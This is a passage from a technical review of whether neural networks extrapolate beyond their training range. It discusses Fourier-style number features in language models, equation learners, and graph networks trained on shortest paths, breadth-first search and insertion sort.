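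A counterexample would be a network that answers correctly outside its training data using a structure that no person supplied. Papazov and colleagues' grid controllers come close because they inferred an expert's hidden states from its recorded actions, but a person wrote the expert.

### Periodic number features in language models

The best candidates for a learned representation are the features that language models develop for numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. Each number, including the answer, is a single token. The model got 99.74% of held-out sums right.

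Zhou and colleagues read off the model's provisional answer after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. They then examined how each layer changed the scores of possible answers. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and others raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, they found strong short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with long waves that track the answer's rough size. The two kinds of wave can identify the answer together. For example, if the long waves raise the scores of answers from 104 to 112 and the short ones raise the scores of answers ending in 8, only 108 gets both increases.

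To check that the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without the short waves in the attention layers, the errors were smaller than 6.

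The waves came from pretraining. The same architecture, trained on the sums from random weights, developed no such waves and reached 94.44% accuracy, with wrong answers often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 53.95% from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained token vectors, froze them and trained the rest from scratch, it got every test sum right in all five runs. This is the strongest evidence for Xu and colleagues' proposal, because a transform learned from general text, which may have included some sums, let a network learn a task it otherwise failed to learn.

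Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same features in three larger models without fine-tuning them. They found that the internal vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

These terms trace a helix, a circle that advances as the number grows. To test whether the models use it, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum such as 23 + 45, then ran it on 61 + 45 with the vector for 61 replaced by the fitted helix's value for 23. They measured how much the score for the answer 68 rose. In GPT-J, it rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own vector for 23 and 3.09 when they used a fitted polynomial with as many terms. Removing the helix from the model's vectors did about as much damage as removing the vectors entirely.

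The models appear to add by rotating around these circles, much as the Fourier number embedding does by design. The helix explained less on other tasks. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, a generic compression of the vectors preserved more of the information needed for the task. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like number representations in six models from three families when the numbers appeared in ordinary sentences.

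These models learned periods of 2, 5 and 10 without a designer specifying them, which counts against a strict reading of Rocha and colleagues' claim. But *Convergent Evolution* shows how much the result depends on choices people made. It compared models of about 300 million parameters trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Periodic spikes appeared in all of them, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the text. But a spike is only useful if a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from its vector. On this test, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer scored 85. An LSTM had a larger spike but stayed at chance, because its vectors for numbers with the same last digit were too spread out.

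The text also mattered. When the experimenters replaced every number with a random draw from the overall frequencies, the spikes remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. So the useful features came from the contexts in which people write numbers, and people write them in base ten. This partly supports Rocha and colleagues, because human notation supplied the structure, but no designer had to identify it and build it in.

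### Numbers outside the trained range

These studies show that pretraining can supply a useful transform, but not that the transform extrapolates. Zhou and colleagues split their sums at random, so the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers from 0 to 99. When they also looked at larger numbers, the values along the main direction in GPT-J's number vectors jumped at 100, which suggests a separate representation for three-digit numbers.

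Token vectors also exist only for numbers that have their own token, so longer numbers are split into several tokens. Periodic features can help with each token, but the network still has to carry between them. *Close enough?* (2026) describes one account of the errors in ten-digit sums, in which noise pushes the model's internal carry signal across a boundary between digits and the answer is off by one.

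Barman and colleagues supplied Fourier-style features directly, which should favour the network. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits, with and without these features, then trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Fourier-style features |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the sum readable | 12.7% | 84.8% |
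| Exact answers, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Exact answers, 16–17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Exact answers, 18–19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the features made the last digit far easier to read, but accuracy still collapsed a few digits past the training lengths. The readout does not fully reflect what the model can do, because the ordinary model got 94.4% of sums right even though its last digit was almost unreadable. It writes the leading digits first, so it may not work out the last one until later. Barman and colleagues also caution that their test cannot separate failing to represent longer numbers from failing to add them.

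*Position as Probability* (2025) reports a more positive result: a Transformer extended addition and other simple algorithmic tasks to longer inputs after purely self-supervised training, in which it learned to predict its training data without separate labels. But for addition, those data include the working step by step, so they contain the procedure. This is closer to learning from an expert's recorded actions than to finding a transform in data that contain no information about the task.

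### Choosing operations from a library

A designer who does not know which nonlinearity a task needs can supply several and select among them through training. Martius and Lampert's equation learner, introduced in *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016), is a feedforward network whose units compute sines, products and other elementary operations instead of max(0, z). A penalty during training switches off unneeded units, leaving a formula that a person can read.

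Training from different starting weights and settings produces many such formulas, and several may fit the data. Martius and Lampert give the example of cos x and the polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24:

| x | cos x | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.542 |
| 3 | −0.990 | −0.125 |
| 10 | −0.839 | 367.667 |

If the training data lie between −1 and 1, held-out data from the same range will hardly separate the two. Martius and Lampert therefore rank the trained networks twice, by validation error and by the number of active units, and choose the one with the smallest value of

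√(error rank² + complexity rank²)

A network that comes second in both rankings scores 2.83, which beats the 4.12 of a network that comes first in one and fourth in the other. The rule is based on the assumption that the simplest formula that fits well is probably the right one.

A network can sometimes learn the representation itself. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) gives an example with four variables in which an equation learner trained only on values between −1 and 1 recovered the equation and extrapolated correctly. The approach fails in harder cases. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018), which extends the method to division, reports that its selection rule could not identify the right network without data from outside the training range. One difficulty is that a correct formula need not be the shortest, since training may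 find sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y more easily than the equivalent sin(x + y).

A few labelled points from outside the training range were enough to fix the formula selection, because wrong formulas make far larger errors there than right ones. This remedy is practical, but it changes the problem, since the designer now needs correct answers from the region where the network is supposed to extrapolate by itself. *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models* (2023) describes a later method that also uses several measured points from outside the training range.

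Rocha and colleagues did not need such points in their search for sin(x² + y²), because the right formula's error on the training data alone was about thirty orders of magnitude below that of the best rival. But their data had no noise. With noisy measurements, even the right formula would have an error about as large as the noise, so the gap would shrink.

They also trained an ordinary neural network with sine activations on the same function, whose values stay between −1 and 1. It fitted the training points much better than a ReLU network, but its error at unseen distances was between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. Although the sine was available throughout the network, gradient descent did not arrange it into the right formula. Rocha and colleagues note that symbolic search also has limits, as it misses a substantial share of known equations in benchmark comparisons.

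Later hybrids combine the two methods. *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2019) connects an equation learner to a network that reads handwritten digits and trains both together, so the system learns its input representation along with the formula. The combined system extrapolated better than a standard network. *Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems* (2024) starts from partly known physical equations, trains a network to model the missing part, and then replaces that network with a formula found by genetic search.

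In all of these systems, a person lists the operations and the system learns from data how to combine them. Xu and colleagues' approach therefore does not require the designer to know the formula, but the designer must still list the right operation.

### Breadth-first search without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to have their network learn its own discrete states for breadth-first search, which it had already executed perfectly with hints. They fixed only the number of states and let the network learn what each one meant during training. The network had to output each node's parent, which is the neighbour one step closer to the start, with ties going to the smallest index.

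They varied the number of states, the size of the training graphs, the length of training and the schedule that gradually hardened the network's choices. No version reached a perfect validation score. They then examined how the best networks worked. A network with k states tended to use them to record how many steps each node was from the start. It found most of the right parents in the first k layers, and beyond distance k its updates no longer followed the search.

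The true algorithm needs only two node states, "discovered" and "not discovered", at any distance from the start. It does not need to store distances, because the round in which a node changes state gives its distance. When the search first reaches a node, any discovered neighbour must be one step closer to the start, since otherwise the search would have reached the node earlier.

With enough states to cover the longest distance in training, a network that counts layers could in principle score perfectly on the training graphs, so the training data would not rule out this solution. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore argue for using as few states as possible. For breadth-first search, they hold that two node states and two edge states, together with a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation graphs, would imply a solution for graphs of any size. This resembles the equation learner's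 preference for simple formulas and has a similar weakness. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova never found a network that met these conditions, and for an unfamiliar problem nobody would know in advance how few states are enough.

### Encoders and operators that adapt

Two studies from 2026 let networks learn more of the representation without removing supervision. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, worked on the encoder, the part that turns an algorithm's current state into vectors. They trained it to reconstruct the state from those vectors while the rest of the network predicted the next one:

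total loss = prediction loss + λ · reconstruction loss

In a second version, they hid some of the hints and made the encoder fill them in from the others. In depth-first search, for example, a node's colour follows from whether it has a discovery time and a finishing time.

On CLRS-30, the average score rose from 83.63% to 87.11% with reconstruction and to 88.41% with hidden hints. The last figure is a little inflated because it is the best result over five settings of how much to hide. Most of the benefit seems to depend on a better encoder, since adding the reconstruction loss to a simple linear encoder helped only slightly and only on some tasks.

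These gains are real but provide little evidence for or against Xu and colleagues' proposal. The encoder reconstructs states that are hints from the small training problems, so it never receives unlabelled data from a wider range. Reconstruction also trains an encoder to keep information, but an encoder can keep everything about two distances without making their minimum easier to compute.

In *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize over Architecture?*, Gutteridge, Bronstein and Dong (2026) present GOBLIN, a system that chooses its graph operators separately for each new graph. The operators either gather information from nodes at an adjustable distance or spread it gradually through the graph. For each candidate operator, GOBLIN fits a linear model to some of the new graph's labelled nodes and scores it on the others. After 25 trials, it keeps four operators and combines their predictions,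 without retraining.

On an artificial task in which each node's label depends on nodes k steps away, GOBLIN classified more than 90% of nodes correctly for every k from 1 to 8. GraphAny, an earlier model with a fixed set of operators that reach at most two steps, had accuracy close to chance beyond k = 1. Adding more operators to GraphAny's fixed set helped somewhat on this task but lowered its average accuracy on 25 standard datasets by 3 to 5 percentage points. This supports choosing operators for each task, though GOBLIN's average on those datasets was only about 2 points above GraphAny's.

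GOBLIN's family of operators already included the one that solves the artificial task, because the formula that generates the labels has the same bell-shaped dependence on distance as one of the family's two kinds of operator. GOBLIN also had labels for half the nodes of the graph it was tested on. Like the equation learners, it used labelled examples from the target to choose among options that people had supplied.

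### A test outside both ranges

Settling this question would require a representation, learned without the task's labels, that gives correct answers far outside both the labelled and the unlabelled data. As a simple first step, a researcher could adapt Zhou and colleagues' experiment with fixed token vectors by training on sums of numbers up to 130 and testing on numbers from 131 to 260. The pretrained vectors cover all these numbers, but the labels cover only half, so success would show that a learned transform can extend a rule beyond the labelled range.

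A full test needs numbers that pretraining has not covered either. One design would pretrain a model on text with numbers of up to six digits and no worked sums, freeze its number representation, train the remaining parts on sums of up to three digits, and then test it on six-digit and sixty-digit numbers. To check that any benefit comes from how people use numbers, one comparison model would start from random vectors and another from vectors pretrained on text with its numbers shuffled.

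If the model succeeded at six digits and failed at sixty, pretraining would have widened the familiar range without teaching a rule that holds outside it. Correct answers at sixty digits, including sums with long carries, would be evidence against Rocha and colleagues' claim, provided the designers had not aligned the digits or written out the steps.

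## Is the right nonlinearity enough? Training data, sparsity and supervision

Under the linear algorithmic alignment hypothesis, some set of training examples leads a well-designed network to the right rule, but the hypothesis does not identify that set. Two networks with the same built-in operation can therefore learn very different rules. Similarly, *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an article in The Gradient, argues that alignment is a good guide to the type of network, but that not every expressive GNN will do well outside the training range.

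### Training graphs that fit the wrong rule

Xu and colleagues trained their maximum-degree network, which had the correct maximum readout, on one family of graphs at a time. It extrapolated well after training on trees, complete graphs or random graphs, but its errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders or 4-regular graphs (in which every node has four neighbours).

Theorem 3 predicts this split, because a constant answer fits a training set of cycles, ladders or 4-regular graphs perfectly. For 4-regular graphs that answer is 4, but a random test graph with 75 nodes and half of the possible edges has a maximum degree of about 47, so the network's answer would be more than 90% too low. The maximum readout cannot help, because the network can fit the training data without using it properly.

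For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues trained the network with minimum aggregation on random graphs and varied p, the probability that an edge joins any two nodes, from 0.05 to 1. The extrapolation error was high for very sparse and very dense training graphs and low in between. They suggest that the networks at both extremes learned degenerate solutions, but they did not identify those solutions.

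Training on dense graphs probably fails because the distances hardly vary. In a complete graph of 30 nodes with roads between 1 and 5 long, the best route through one other node has a median length of about 2.9, and the direct road is sometimes shorter. Fewer than 1% of the distances exceed 4. Distances in a sparse test graph, with roads up to 10 long, can be several times larger.

Training on very sparse graphs may hurt extrapolation because test nodes receive many more messages. A node in a 30-node graph with p = 0.05 has one or two neighbours, while a node in a 60-node test graph with p = 0.5 has about 30. The minimum keeps the lowest message, so one message that is too low makes the answer wrong. If 1% of messages were too low, a node with two neighbours would be wrong 2% of the time and a node with 30 neighbours 26% of the time.

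The best training graphs therefore depend on the task. Complete graphs work well for maximum degree but poorly for shortest paths. *Learning to Pool in Graph Neural Networks for Extrapolation* (2021) describes a similar experiment with three graph-level tasks and a trainable pooling operation. On all three tasks, networks extrapolated well to other structures if they had trained on random graphs with independently placed edges, or on random graphs grown by attaching new nodes mostly to well-connected ones. Training on 4-regular graphs, ladders, trees or expanders (sparse but well-connected graphs) gave poor results, although trees had been enough for Xu and colleagues' maximum-degree network.

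### Eight graphs that determine one round

In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026) list a small set of training graphs and prove that a GNN trained on them computes K rounds of Bellman-Ford if it comes close enough to the minimum of a particular loss.

Their network takes a minimum over messages, as Xu and colleagues' does, but its inputs are more helpful. Each node starts with a distance, which is 0 for the source and, for every other node, a placeholder β larger than the sum of all road lengths. The network therefore doesn't have to turn a marker into a large number.

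The simplest version has one round and five trainable numbers, a, b, c, r and e:

new h[u] = σ(r · min over neighbours v of σ(a·h[v] + b·w(v,u) + c) + e)

Here σ(z) is max(0, z), and each node counts as its own neighbour at distance 0. The network is exact if r is positive, r·a = 1, r·b = 1 and r·c + e = 0. Many settings satisfy these conditions, such as a = b = 2, r = 0.5 and c = e = 0.

Eight tiny graphs are enough to force these conditions. Four of them consist of one road from the source, with lengths 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the correct output at the far end is the road's length. The network can produce its output there in only three ways:

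- The minimum picks the message based on β, and the output is the same for every road.
- The inner σ returns 0, and the output is again the same for every road.
- Both stages are active, and the output is r·b·(length) + r·c + e.

Each of the two constant outputs can match at most one of the four lengths, so at least two roads must use the formula. A straight line that returns two different lengths unchanged has slope 1 and intercept 0, so r·b = 1 and r·c + e = 0. The other four graphs have two roads, the second of length 0, and start with the distances after one round. Applying the same argument to them gives r·a = 1.

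The result also holds approximately. If every prediction on the eight graphs is within ε/20 of the truth, then the output on any graph lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε, where x is the true distance after one round. An error below 0.001 on the eight graphs therefore guarantees an error of at most 2% of the true distance plus 0.02 on any graph, whatever its size or the length of its roads.

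### Why a larger network needs a penalty

A network with several layers and wide MLPs has too many weights for a few graphs to determine. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty:

loss = mean absolute error + η · (number of non-zero weights)

Suppose the network has L layers, each of its MLPs has m layers, and the training graphs contain M nodes that the source can reach. The main theorem requires L to be at least K and the loss to be within ε of its smallest possible value, where

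ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K))

Every K-round distance on every graph is then correct to within a fraction Mε. For two rounds, two layers and two-layer MLPs, the bracket is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, so the error is guaranteed to be below 5%. A smaller ε lowers it further.

The proof has four steps.

1. **Count the weights that are enough.** A network can run K rounds exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero weights. Each update MLP needs one per layer, and so does each of K aggregation MLPs, which also need a second weight in the first layer because they add two inputs.
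2. **Show that fewer weights fail.** Any network with fewer non-zero weights makes a large error on one of the training graphs, and this costs more than the penalty it saves. In the example, the smallest possible loss is therefore 10η. An eleventh weight would add η, which is more than the permitted ε, so a network that meets the condition has exactly ten.
3. **Collapse the network.** With so few weights, each MLP passes on a single number, and the whole network reduces to K updates of the form h[k][u] = μₖ · min over neighbours v of (h[k−1][v] + νₖ · w(v,u)).
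4. **Pin down the remaining numbers.** The training paths have roads of non-zero length in different positions. Fitting them all leaves almost no room for the network to stretch a road in any position.

The last step does not make every μ and ν equal to 1. A network can double all the distances in the first round and still get the right answer if it doubles the road lengths in the second round and then halves the total. In the four-town example, A's distance of 1 becomes 2 after the first round, and the route through A to T gives ½ · (2 + 2 · 5) = 6, which is correct.

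Under the theorem, a researcher can obtain a guarantee for graphs of any size by comparing a trained network's loss on the small training set with the smallest possible loss, which is known in advance. Papazov and colleagues could not get such a guarantee by testing their grid controllers, because some controllers are correct on every short sum but wrong on longer ones. Here the sparsity condition excludes such networks, since they would need more non-zero weights.

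The guarantee covers only K rounds, though, and applies only to a network already close to the minimum. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent gets that close.

### With and without the penalty

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of non-zero weights (the L0 penalty), because a small change in a weight almost never changes that number. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced it with the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 penalty). They also used squared instead of absolute errors and added eight more path graphs to make training easier.

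They trained networks with two layers and 64 hidden units on two rounds of Bellman-Ford. The 200 test graphs were cycles of three or four nodes, complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, and dense random graphs. The average relative error was 0.006 with the L1 penalty and 0.288 without it. Both networks had minimum aggregation and the same training graphs, so the right nonlinearity and a carefully chosen training set were not enough by themselves.

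Nerem and colleagues also tested larger, sparser random graphs, with an average of five neighbours per node. They applied each trained network once, giving two rounds, or three times in a row, giving six.

| Nodes | No penalty, two rounds | No penalty, six rounds | L1 penalty, two rounds | L1 penalty, six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 |
| 500 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 |
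| 1,000 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |

Over two rounds, graph size had almost no effect on either network's error. With more rounds on 1,000-node graphs, the error of the network without a penalty grew about fivefold, from 0.0183 to 0.0951, while the error of the network with the penalty barely changed.

The theorem concerns the L0 penalty, but the experiments used L1, and the two can favour different networks. An L1 penalty also shrinks necessary weights. Suppose a single weight a has to reproduce a road of length 5, and the loss is (5a − 5)² + 0.1·|a|. The loss is smallest at a = 0.998, whereas an L0 penalty would leave a at 1. Nerem and colleagues computed the L0 loss of the L1-trained network afterwards and found that it was low enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore covers that network, but this does not show that L1 training will succeed for more rounds.

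*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, proves a similar theorem for an L1 penalty with a different strength for each layer, which gradient descent can use. K + 1 path graphs are enough for training, but the network must have exactly K layers, its aggregation may pass on only one number, and both the penalty strength and the training road lengths grow exponentially with K. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that this could be prohibitive, and they do not prove that gradient descent finds the solution either.

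They compared penalties on a mixed set of random, complete, star and path graphs. At 1,024 nodes, the error was 0.0033 with their layered penalty, 0.0056 with plain L1 and 0.0369 with L2, which penalizes the squares of the weights. The L2 results varied greatly across the three random starts. L2 may be a poor substitute because it favors spreading a computation over many weights, while the theorem relies on concentrating it in a few. For example, splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5, but leaves the sum of absolute values at 1 and raises the number of nonzero weights from one to two.

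Two further experiments show that a penalty cannot make up for a missing part of the algorithm. When Wittig and colleagues removed the label that identifies the source, the error rose from about 0.003 to above 0.8. This failure is unavoidable, because without the label the network cannot distinguish the nodes in a ring of identical roads. A two-layer network also failed to learn three rounds, with an error of 1.54 at 64 nodes, but applying a two-round network twice worked for four rounds, with an error of 0.004.

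These tests mostly measure how well a network handles changes in size and unseen structure. The training paths had roads of length 50, plus copies with lengths of 25 and 100, and the test roads were between 1 and 100 long.

### When a finite training set can cover every graph size

Wittig and colleagues also offer a more general explanation of why a few small graphs can be enough. A function has Lipschitz constant B if its output never changes by more than B times the change in its input. Suppose that every possible input x lies within a distance r of some training example x′. The network's error at x is then at most the sum of

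- the change in the network's output between x and x′,
- the network's error at x′, and
- the change in the true answer between x′ and x.

If both constants are 2, r is 0.01 and the training error is 0.001, the total is at most 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.041. The training data keep r small, and a penalty keeps the network's constant from growing.

This works for graphs of any size because each node takes the minimum of its neighbours' messages. A node with a thousand neighbours that all send the same message gets the same result as a node with one, so a huge graph can be very close to a small one. The argument therefore treats size shift as interpolation. It does not extend to value shift, because it requires the numbers on nodes and edges to stay in a bounded range.

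Counting neighbours has no such shortcut. The degrees in complete graphs of 10 and 11 nodes differ by 1, as do those in complete graphs of 1,000 and 1,001 nodes, so no finite set of examples can come close to every possible degree. Yet Theorem 3 shows that a network in the NTK regime can learn the maximum degree from four graphs. Wittig and colleagues' conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

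### A sorting network that ignores its hints

A network can fit an algorithm's answers without fitting the hints meant to make it follow the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by inserting one number at a time. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss on the final output fell quickly while the loss on the hints hardly moved, and the one hint they tracked stayed inaccurate throughout.

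They then took the part of the network that reads off the final answer and applied it to the internal states after every step, using 64 lists of 16 numbers each.

| After step | Lists whose sorted order the decoder could already read |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 52 |

Insertion sort needed 14 steps for 5 of these lists and 15 for the other 59. The network had the answer to half of the lists by step 4, at least ten steps earlier than insertion sort, so it can't have been following that algorithm.

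The baseline's graph makes a shortcut easy because it joins every number to every other. The network has to identify each number's predecessor in the sorted order, which is the largest number below it. In principle, a node can find this by comparing itself with all the others at once. Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that an early answer does not prove which procedure the network uses.

Such a shortcut could work at any length if the comparisons were exact. But learned comparisons have limited precision, and the numbers get closer together as lists grow. When 16 random numbers between 0 and 1 are sorted, neighboring numbers are about 0.06 apart on average. With 64 numbers, the average gap is about 0.015.

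### A perfect sorter that needs one more signal

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that can do little except insertion sort. It places the numbers on a chain in which each position is linked only to its neighbours. Each position also has one of six discrete states that record its role, such as "the number now being inserted". For each pair of neighbours, the program supplies a bit showing which number is larger, so the network does not have to learn to compare numbers. A learned gate determines whether the two numbers swap.

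In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the network has to insert the 3. It swaps the 3 with the 6 and then with the 4, and stops because 2 is smaller than 3. The network must then select the 7 as the next number to insert. But the comparison that ended the insertion happened several positions away, and information moves along the chain only one position per step. The designers therefore added a virtual node, which gathers information from all the links and sends a summary to every position.

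After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network correctly sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers. The longest lists are a demanding test because sorting a random list of 128 numbers takes about 4,200 steps, compared with about 70 for a list of 16. Generalizing to values distributed differently from those in training is also trivial, because the learned parts receive comparison bits instead of the numbers.

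In training, the network received the correct states and numbers after every step, along with a signal showing the virtual node whether the current insertion was finished. Without this signal, the network sorted 0% of the lists at every length, including 16, even though it still had the comparison bits, the discrete states and the other hints, and the virtual node had access to the information it needed.

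This was a failure to learn the task, not a failure to extrapolate. The loss may partly explain this. At any step, at least 12 of the 16 positions have no role, and most of them keep that state, so a network can get most of its training targets right without detecting the end of an insertion. But a single mistake in detecting it disrupts the rest of the sort.

The perfect scores also don't guarantee correct answers at every list length. The virtual node uses softmax attention over all the links, so if the relevant link's score leads the others by a fixed amount, its share of the weight shrinks as lists grow. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoided this weakness with hard attention.

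### Separating the conditions

Besides the right operation, the successful networks had training examples on which simpler, wrong rules fail, and either rounding or a sparsity penalty to limit what the trained parts could do. Many also had direct supervision on the decisions that the algorithm depends on. Even Nerem and colleagues provided some of this supervision, since several of their training graphs start from distances that Bellman-Ford had already computed.

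But no study shows that all of these conditions are necessary. Xu and colleagues trained their shortest-path network without hints or a sparsity penalty, using only a very weak penalty on its squared weights, and its reported extrapolation error was 0.0. They used 10,000 training graphs, while Nerem and colleagues used a small set of paths, so plentiful and varied data may substitute for a sparsity penalty. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's breadth-first search results support this, since adding 200 dense graphs to the training set removed every failure.

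To find out, a researcher could train one GNN on shortest paths and vary four choices independently:

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Minimum | Sum |
| Training graphs | Nerem and colleagues' paths | 10,000 varied random graphs |
| Penalty | None | L1 |
| Targets | Final distances only | Distances after every round |

This gives 16 combinations, each needing perhaps ten random starts. The tests should cover larger graphs, longer roads and more rounds separately, because the table of repeated passes shows that an error can be invisible in one test and obvious in another. If varied graphs and minimum aggregation work over hundreds of rounds without a sparsity penalty, sparsity mainly reduces the amount of data needed. If they work for three rounds but drift later, the network needs a restriction on its weights even with good data.

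The experiment also needs a control with hand-set weights, to separate faults of the architecture from faults of the training. *Quantifying Mechanistic Gaps in Algorithmic Reasoning via Neural Compilation* (2025) gives a method for setting a GNN's weights analytically so that it runs a known algorithm. It uses such networks to study what GNNs learn when trained on breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford, where the learned algorithms range from effective to ineffective.

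Insertion sort needs the same treatment, because Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed only the virtual node's signal. The most informative next step would be to keep that signal and remove the comparison bits, so that the network has to learn to compare numbers between 0 and 1. If the second view is right, it should still sort lists of 16 but make more mistakes on longer lists, where the numbers are closer together.
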